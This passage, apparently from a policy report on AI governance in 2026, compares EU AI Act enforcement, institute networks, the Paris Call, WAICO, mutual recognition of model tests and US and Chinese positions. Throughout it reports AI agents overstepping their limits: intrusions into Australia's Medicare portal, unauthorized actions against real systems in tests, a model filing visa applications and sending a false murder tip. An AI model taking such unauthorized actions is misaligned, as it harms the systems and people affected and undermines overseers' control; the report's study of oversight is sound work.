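Because the formula uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum fine is a smaller share of current turnover for companies that are growing quickly. If the large developer's turnover doubled to €80 billion in the year of the decision, the maximum fine would be only 1.5% of that year's turnover. The maximum also depends on which companies' turnover is counted. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets turnover as that of the whole corporate group, and on that basis Christoph estimates that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could be fined more than €9 billion.

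Even so, the 3% maximum is lower than the 4% under the GDPR and the 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is also less than half the 7% maximum for practices the AI Act bans, so a developer that mishandles a catastrophic risk faces a lower maximum fine than a company that uses AI for banned forms of manipulation.

### Appeals and delays

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the Commission's file. Only named outside lawyers and experts may read confidential documents without redactions, and the Commission can withhold some documents even from them.

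A developer can challenge the Commission's binding decisions before the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings pause it.

These deadlines are long for an industry that releases new frontier models every few months. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case, and the Court of Justice did not confirm that the fine was void until 2024. The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act faster, but it took two years to fine X, formerly Twitter, €120 million after opening proceedings in December 2023. A possible fine might still influence a company's plans for its next model, but it won't stop a dangerous model within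 weeks.

### The AI Office and national authorities

EU lawmakers put general-purpose models under one central authority partly to avoid the problems of the GDPR, which national regulators enforce. Christoph notes that critics accuse some of these regulators of applying the law inconsistently and with too few staff. That authority, the AI Office, is a department of the Commission. EU law would limit the powers of a separate agency more tightly.

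The Office shares supervision of AI systems, meaning products built on models, with national authorities. Under Article 75, which the EU amended in 2026, the Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a German company's recruitment software that runs on an American model. They also supervise systems in some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure and policing, even when one company makes both the model and the system. The Act leaves national security to the member states.

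A national authority that needs information about the model behind a product can ask the AI Office to get it, and the Office must pass on what is relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a breach in an area the Office oversees, it can request an investigation, and the Office must say within four months whether it will start one. In return, national officials must help the Office with inspections in their countries.

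Several countries were slow to prepare for this work. Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27. Three of those appointments were not yet final. The list may have been out of date.

The AI Office is short of staff too. The two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of advanced models employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring them to around 111, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, and considers the Office's projected budget inadequate, Christoph reports. The outside experts help, but developers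 want to hire such people as well. The EU could therefore improve the regulator's capacity more directly than Bradford's other conditions, by spending more.

### What other regions lack

Few regional organisations have the legal tools that the EU used. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so their parliaments don't have to pass their own versions. The Commission can fine companies, and the EU courts can overrule both the Commission and national governments. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consensus and has no comparable court, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. The African Union adopted an AI strategy the same year but has no authority that can fine a developer.

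Some regions already have some of what a regional regulator would need. The Andean Community (Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) has a court and common laws that apply directly in its member states. COMESA, a common market of 21 African states, has a competition authority that can review mergers and fine companies. Either could in principle extend these arrangements to AI.

The EU's market size would be harder to reproduce. ASEAN's combined economy is about a fifth of the EU's, and those of the Andean Community and COMESA are smaller still. A frontier developer could leave such a market at little cost, and would have more reason to if the regulator asked for its source code. Several regions could increase the pressure by making the same demand at once, but they would then have to coordinate with one another, much as supporters of peer arrangements propose.

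## The case for peer arrangements between national authorities

Governments can start a peer arrangement without a treaty because each national authority keeps its own powers. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to link their AI institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to reach the stage where regulators could impose fines. The network was faster to set up partly because it is less ambitious and can't fine anyone.

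Peers can also learn from one another's methods, since nobody knows yet how best to supervise a frontier model. The EU has begun by sending developers formal questions, while Britain has set up an institute to test models. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November 2026 that states could monitor models in different ways, but she also wanted closer exchanges on assessing risk, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Governments can learn from such exchanges only if they measure results in comparable ways, and much of their joint work so far has gone into making their measurements comparable.

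The third argument is that peer arrangements can include states that would refuse a supranational body. Britain and France did not sign the Nordic leaders' call when it launched in September. Seven weeks later both signed the Paris Call, which, unlike the Nordic call, doesn't raise the idea of a new international institution. That fits the argument, although France, as the host, had another obvious reason to sign.

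### A regime complex instead of a regulator

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Klein and Patrick (2024) expect AI governance to take this form in their Carnegie Endowment working paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. One of their examples is climate policy, where the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol, a scientific panel, several funds and development banks, the G20 and a network of cities all deal with climate change, and none has authority over the others.

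AI raises several problems, from understanding the science to restricting military uses, and separate bodies can work on each. Governments can choose each body's members to suit its task. A scientific assessment may need every country, while a sensitive security test may only be possible among a few that trust one another. Where a treaty would take years or might never be agreed, governments can begin with non-binding principles and build them into existing organisations later.

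Klein and Patrick see two main disadvantages. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and citizens will find it hard to hold any government responsible. Rival powers also have more room to forum shop and set up competing bodies. In cyberspace, discord among the major powers has badly fragmented governance. To limit these problems, Klein and Patrick recommend agreeing on shared principles early and keeping membership broad on some subjects. They approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

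By late 2026, AI governance looked much as they had predicted. Singapore belongs to both a South-East Asian safety network and a global network of institutes. Indonesia and Laos belong to the South-East Asian network and have also signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-led organisation. Kazakhstan signed that agreement and the Nordic call. The rivalry also shows in the membership of the five arrangements below, none of which includes both the United States and China.

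| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Information duties | Testing | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | The eleven ASEAN states | Political declaration | None that bind | No right of access to models | None |
| International network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Voluntary cooperation | Members decide what to share | Joint exercises, mainly to improve methods | None |
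| Council of Europe AI convention | States in Europe and beyond, and the EU | Treaty that needs five ratifications to take effect | Regular reports to the other parties | Each state requires tests "where appropriate" | None |
| Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Non-binding declaration | Promises to publish non-sensitive test results and improve incident reporting | Developers support outside tests "where appropriate" | None |
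| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 states at signing, 38 founding members by November 2026 | Treaty awaiting national approvals | None among its announced aims | None among its announced aims | None among its announced aims |

### The institute networks and their joint tests

The global network has done the most testing of the five. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice.

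In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes held their first joint exercise, a pilot to find out whether separate institutes could run the same evaluation. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, ability in several languages and a tendency to invent facts when it should rely on a given text.

Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model then evaluated the answers.

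The safeguards' strength varied with language and type of harm. The AI judge's reliability varied too, so people still had to check its verdicts. A regulator in Nairobi could therefore learn something from this exercise that an English-language test in London would not have revealed. But because anyone could download the models, the exercise didn't show whether the institutes could get a developer to give them access to an unreleased model.

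A third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. Because testing agents was still so new, the institutes concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on comparing the models' abilities. That was sensible preparation, but the results are of little help in judging which models are dangerous.

ASEAN (2025) announced the newer ASEAN AI Safety Network in a declaration at its Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025, citing a shared interest in AI's potential and in reducing its risks. The declaration creates no legal duties, and under ASEAN's consensus rule one reluctant member can hold up anything stronger. The network could still do useful work on languages, since the ten covered in the 2025 exercise did not include Thai, Vietnamese or Tagalog. Singapore, the only ASEAN state in the global network,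 could pass on that network's methods.

The African Union has less to build on. Its 2024 strategy encourages members to write their own AI policies, and its convention on cybersecurity and personal data took effect in 2023, but neither sets up testing of frontier models. Kenya is the only African member of NAAIMES. National law may develop sooner, since Schwab and colleagues count draft rules in Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding for AI providers in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped.

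### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November 2026 to agree on the Paris Call. Official lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies it names are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

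The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The states are probably missing because the Canadian government was still updating its page, but that does not explain why the later Dutch list omits Sakana AI.

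The wording also differs in one place, where the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need immediate results and the Canadian text does not. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed any version, and BetaKit notes that Google and Meta have not joined either.

In the Paris Call, the developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The Paris Call is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, which may not fully cover models in testing. The promise to support independent evaluators is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate" and within existing arrangements.

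Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognise that their laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. They and the companies also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and put testing tools and results in a public repository.

The signatories "recognize the value" of common incident categories, of timely incident reports, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline for reporting. A company that discovered another intrusion like the one at Medicare could still decide when to tell the government concerned without openly breaking its commitments. Libnanews reported that the French presidency gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no penalties for ignoring them.

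### Two treaties with different members

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A state that has only signed the convention isn't bound to carry it out.

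Parties to the convention must have procedures for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where they think it appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use. They must also set up national oversight and report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss a weak report but can't penalise anyone. Each state may apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or choose other measures that meet the convention's aims.

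Two exceptions limit how the convention could apply to frontier models. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that broke into a health system during a test might well meet that condition, but the convention leaves national authorities to decide.

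Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate the text. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American and none were from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the negotiations had ended.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, started with a very different group. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the "Global South", a common name for poorer and middle-income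 countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and said that every nation needed a seat at the table (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

WAICO will be an independent organisation based in Shanghai, with the stated purpose of keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building expertise in poorer countries. Those aims may well attract governments that want access to AI as much as protection from it, but they don't commit China to letting other members test a Chinese model.

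### Testing a model once for several countries

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's tests or certificates as its own. This would spare developers repeated tests without a single regulator, and countries without a laboratory could rely on those that have one. For a frontier model, the process might work as follows:

1. The authorities agree on a protocol. It sets out which dangerous abilities to look for, what tools the model may use and how hard testers must try to bring those abilities out.
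2. They inspect one another's laboratories and agree on which ones to trust.
3. One authority, probably in the developer's home state, tests the model before release. It reports the results in a common format and records the exact version and safeguards it tested.
4. The others accept the results without repeating the tests. Each applies its own law to them, so one country may allow the model while another restricts it.
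5. If the developer changes the model substantially, the testing authority repeats the relevant tests. Any authority can stop accepting results that it no longer trusts.

Governments already have a peer arrangement for chemical safety. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed common test guidelines and quality rules, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Several non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and industry more than €300 million a year.

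Computer security is a closer parallel to AI, and governments have been more cautious there. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, which grades the depth of testing on a seven-level scale, more than thirty countries accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. In 2014 they lowered the general limit for recognition from the fourth level to the second, with an exception for products that meet a specification the members have written together. Governments seem willing to rely on foreign testers for basic checks but want a say in designing the deeper ones. They could easily take the same approach to tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

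Test results are harder to rely on for AI than for chemicals, because a developer can change a tested model's safeguards within a day. The multilingual exercise of 2025 also suggests that Kenya couldn't adequately judge a model's answers in Kiswahili from a certificate based on English prompts. Countries could address the language problem by accepting the main test and adding a short one in their own languages.

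Relying on a single test also makes mistakes more costly. Suppose that any one authority has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three authorities test independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If two of them accept the other's result, the chance stays at 20%. These numbers are only an illustration. Real testers use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so repeating a test would help less than the calculation implies. A second test may still be worth paying for when checking for the most dangerous abilities.

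None of the five arrangements has a full system of mutual recognition. The Paris Call comes closest, committing its signatories to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". That allows a government to adopt a standard written elsewhere but doesn't oblige it to accept another government's test results. The common format and shared repository would be useful groundwork for mutual recognition.

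### What national authorities have to share

Mutual recognition matters most where the law requires developers to test their models. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU has such a requirement. Authorities elsewhere could accept a foreign test as useful information, but they have no domestic testing requirement for it to satisfy.

Their study provides the most detailed evidence on what such authorities can do. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They searched in English or in languages they knew well, and did not rely on news reports or summaries. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Peru and Nigeria, but not the United States or China.

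The researchers recorded individual provisions because a long AI strategy may contain no duties. A provision counted as a rule on evaluation only if it required a particular body or company to measure or check a specified thing. The researchers recorded an absence only after completing a search and asking an outside expert whether they had missed anything. AI models helped extract much of the material, and the paper is still a draft.

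Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas the study covers, but only five have more than one in every area. Four-fifths of the responsible bodies have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Governments that deal with the models themselves have mostly built the capacity to observe them, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. If such a body finds that a model helps people make a biological weapon, it can advise a minister or publish a warning, but it can't order the developer to fix the model.

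The study may understate what governments can do in practice. It excludes national security and defence, where officials may have stronger powers, and voluntary agreements with companies, through which many institutes get access to models. It also describes what the rules allow, so it can't show whether developers listen to institutes that have no power over them.

### Whether warnings work without penalties

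Critics say arrangements like these lack a means of enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA made this objection to the Paris Call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before.

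Supporters reply that a test or warning can be useful even if nobody can punish the developer. The best evidence comes from 2025, when the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's systems without any power to fine the company. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute also reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

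In these cases the company had good reason to cooperate, since the flaws threatened its own customers. Voluntary cooperation would be much harder to secure if an institute found that a profitable model should stay off the market for six months. The institutes also depend on access that others can withdraw, as Britain found when it lost access to American models. Chatham House, a British research institute cited by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that serious global coordination is possible while private firms hold the data on what their models can do. It expects a breakthrough only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

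Warnings can help other testers as well as developers. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people. Even without power over anyone, other institutes could use the disclosure to strengthen their own test environments before repeating the experiment.

Some supporters expect voluntary practices to become effectively mandatory as customers and investors start to demand the tests that institutes recommend. Peer review among financial regulators has a longer record from which to judge whether this sort of pressure works. There is little evidence either way for AI, because the Paris Call is only weeks old and the joint exercises have so far been mostly about methods.

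The evidence on incident reporting is less encouraging. Australia and the United States had belonged to the institute network for more than a year when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, yet Australia still had to wait for the company to report it. The network doesn't require members to pass on incidents, and American officials may not have known of this one. Even governments that want to share reports would first have to reconcile different definitions. Research that Schwab and colleagues cite found that the "critical safety incidents" in California's law have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. It also found no duty to report near misses.

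Governments could close much of this gap without a common body that can impose fines. Each government would have to require developers in its territory to report intrusions promptly, and would then have to tell the country concerned. For most frontier models, American or Chinese law would have to impose the reporting duty.

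## The case for leaving enforcement to the countries where developers are based

A developer's home country can compel it directly. American police with a warrant can enter a laboratory and copy its records, prosecutors can make its engineers testify, and a judge can order the company to stop a training run. An Australian prosecutor who wants the same records from an unwilling company usually has to ask the US Justice Department for them. A panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average, and newer models overtake many frontier models in less time than that.

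Supporters of home-country enforcement conclude that a common body could add little. It would still need the home government to carry out any search, and it could delay an emergency response if national officials had to consult it first. But those officials need a legal basis for using their powers. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so a court would need some other reason to stop an American training run, such as a breach of computer crime law.

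Voters can also punish a national government that regulates badly, whereas few people could name an official at an international agency, let alone remove one. The American midterm elections of November 2026 give this argument some support. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans to investigate AI companies. The poll combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about safety. The argument also doesn't apply to China, where citizens can't vote their government out.

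The third concern is secrecy, because a foreign inspector might learn how a company trains its models or copy the weights, which fit on a few portable drives. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use some of the same models. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

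Other treaties have reduced the risk that inspections expose secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter, provided it tries to answer their questions in some other way. AI inspectors could similarly test a model on the developer's own computers and leave without a copy. They would still learn what the model can do, though, and a government may regard the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as a military secret.

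Supporters of home-country enforcement disagree about what the home country should do. The Trump administration opposes most binding rules. Many Democrats in Congress want strict national rules, which American officials would enforce without outside supervision. Others would accept wider oversight, but only after the United States and China have reached an agreement, because nobody else can make either of them comply. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2023 for starting with talks between the two countries.

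### The American government's position

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), which says that Americans "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

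On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
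- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These promises cover training, where the summer's intrusions began. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. The accord has no penalties either, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

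Within two weeks, the administration took a harder line on incidents. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy and must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 9 October, Anthropic told the Force about several past incidents. During testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model.

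The Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and pointed out that it named no penalties. The statement also didn't define an incident. A company might still hesitate to ignore the demand, because one of the Force's co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. But for now the demand depends more on that kind of pressure than on any specific legal duty.

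Trump has refused to slow AI development. On 26 September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 19 November, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His administration does cooperate with other countries when this serves its industrial aims, as in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

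### State laws and the fight in Congress

Some American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. California and New York have laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers, while an Illinois law on workplace AI applies to employers.

| State | In force from | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report publicly on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
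| New York | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring | Avoid discriminatory uses and tell workers when AI plays a part | Workers can claim damages |

The penalties for developers under these laws are small. For the developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Still, these laws can influence what a company does before it releases a model, and California officials can enforce theirs against OpenAI and Anthropic without another country's help.

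Most of the categories in California's definition of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. Even if OpenAI had been required to report it, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law doesn't require developers to notify foreign victims.

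The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As first written, it would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

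Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have large majorities in January, but not the two-thirds of both chambers they would need to override a veto. Strong federal rules therefore still need the support of Trump or many Republicans.

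### China's controls at home and its view of oversight abroad

China regulates AI services through binding national rules. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can inspect these services and make companies explain their training data and algorithms, but must keep trade and state secrets confidential. These powers are much stronger than any in the White House accord, although China uses them to control political speech as well as to reduce safety risks.

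The Interim Measures apply only to models that a company has offered to the public in China. An agent that escaped during an internal test might break China's cybersecurity laws, but the Measures would not have required anyone to assess it first.

Chinese leaders speak much more warmly of international cooperation than Trump does. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution for AI and asked those who supply AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Xi said in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That summer he also called for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems.

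None of these statements includes an offer to let foreign officials inspect a Chinese developer. China argues for global governance, but so far it supervises its own companies alone. An international body without inspection rights would suit that policy, because China would have a say in other countries' rules while keeping control of its own developers.

### The US–China dialogue

In Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi took a first step towards an agreement. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a direct channel for communicating about incidents.

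The US and Chinese governments describe the agreement slightly differently. The White House said in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that they had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the American side said both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". Xi had spoken of continuing a dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

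The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents but left it almost undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

Officials were due to work out the details when the leaders met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump there that both countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).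 It is unclear whether the channel has opened or whether the promised November exchange took place.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, reported the most specific result the day after the meeting. He said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but it rests on one official's account and does not address how companies test their models.

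Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union show how much a channel of this kind could leave out.

| Agreement | What each side must tell the other | Whether the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing in particular; either side can send a message | No |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | No right of inspection |
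| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | The number and location of the missiles | Yes, inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of missile plants |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Not yet defined | No inspection rights announced |

As announced, the AI channel is closest to a hotline, the lowest rung on the ladder of delegation. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could calm the situation. But a hotline doesn't work if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

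Defining which incidents each government must report would make the channel resemble the 1971 agreement, without requiring inspectors. Supporters of starting with the two powers can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline and reached intrusive inspections 24 years later. In the meantime, a bilateral channel would give Australia or Kenya no right to hear about an incident, even if it happened on their own computers.

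### People harmed abroad

The main weakness of leaving enforcement to the home state is that its officials don't answer to people harmed abroad. If an American agent enters Australia's health system, Australians can't vote for the American officials who decide how strictly to supervise its developer. For example, the Super Intelligence Force's October statement asked Anthropic to help "the affected entities and any harmed Americans" and asked companies to cooperate with federal and state police. Foreign organisations might count as affected entities, but the Force did not mention foreign governments or foreign victims.

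Supporters of home-state enforcement usually reply that the home state will protect foreigners while protecting its own people. A model that can break into an Australian portal can probably break into an American one, and the safeguards that prevent both come from the same training and testing. This argument is good for catastrophic risks that would affect everyone, but weaker when a model fails mainly in languages that few Americans speak, or when the home state values a dangerous ability for its own spies. A home government can also use its control against an ally, as the American request to withhold models from Britain showed.

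Foreign victims can sometimes sue in the courts of a company's home country. But after a 1984 gas leak from a Bhopal plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people, an American judge sent the victims' claims against the American parent company back to India. An American court would have less reason to turn away a case about an agent that a developer was running on computers in California. The victim would still have to prove damage, though, and the Medicare intrusion seems to have caused little.

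Governments could also leave enforcement with the home state and give outsiders a formal claim against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal ordered it to pay compensation and, in 1941, set limits on the smelter's emissions, without American inspectors having to take over the plant. A similar agreement on AI could oblige the United States to make developers promptly notify foreign victims of harm and pay for the damage.

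Canada had a reason to accept such a principle because smoke from Detroit factories was drifting into Ontario. Australia has no frontier developer whose agents might end up in American government systems, so it has much less to offer in return.

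## Can a regulator reach developers in another country?

Australia had to wait for OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion, but in 2026 the European Union and Britain both tried to get more from American developers, the EU through a law and Britain through the companies' voluntary cooperation.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about the summer's incidents before making them public, officials told reporters on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models two days later. It calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not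 enough.

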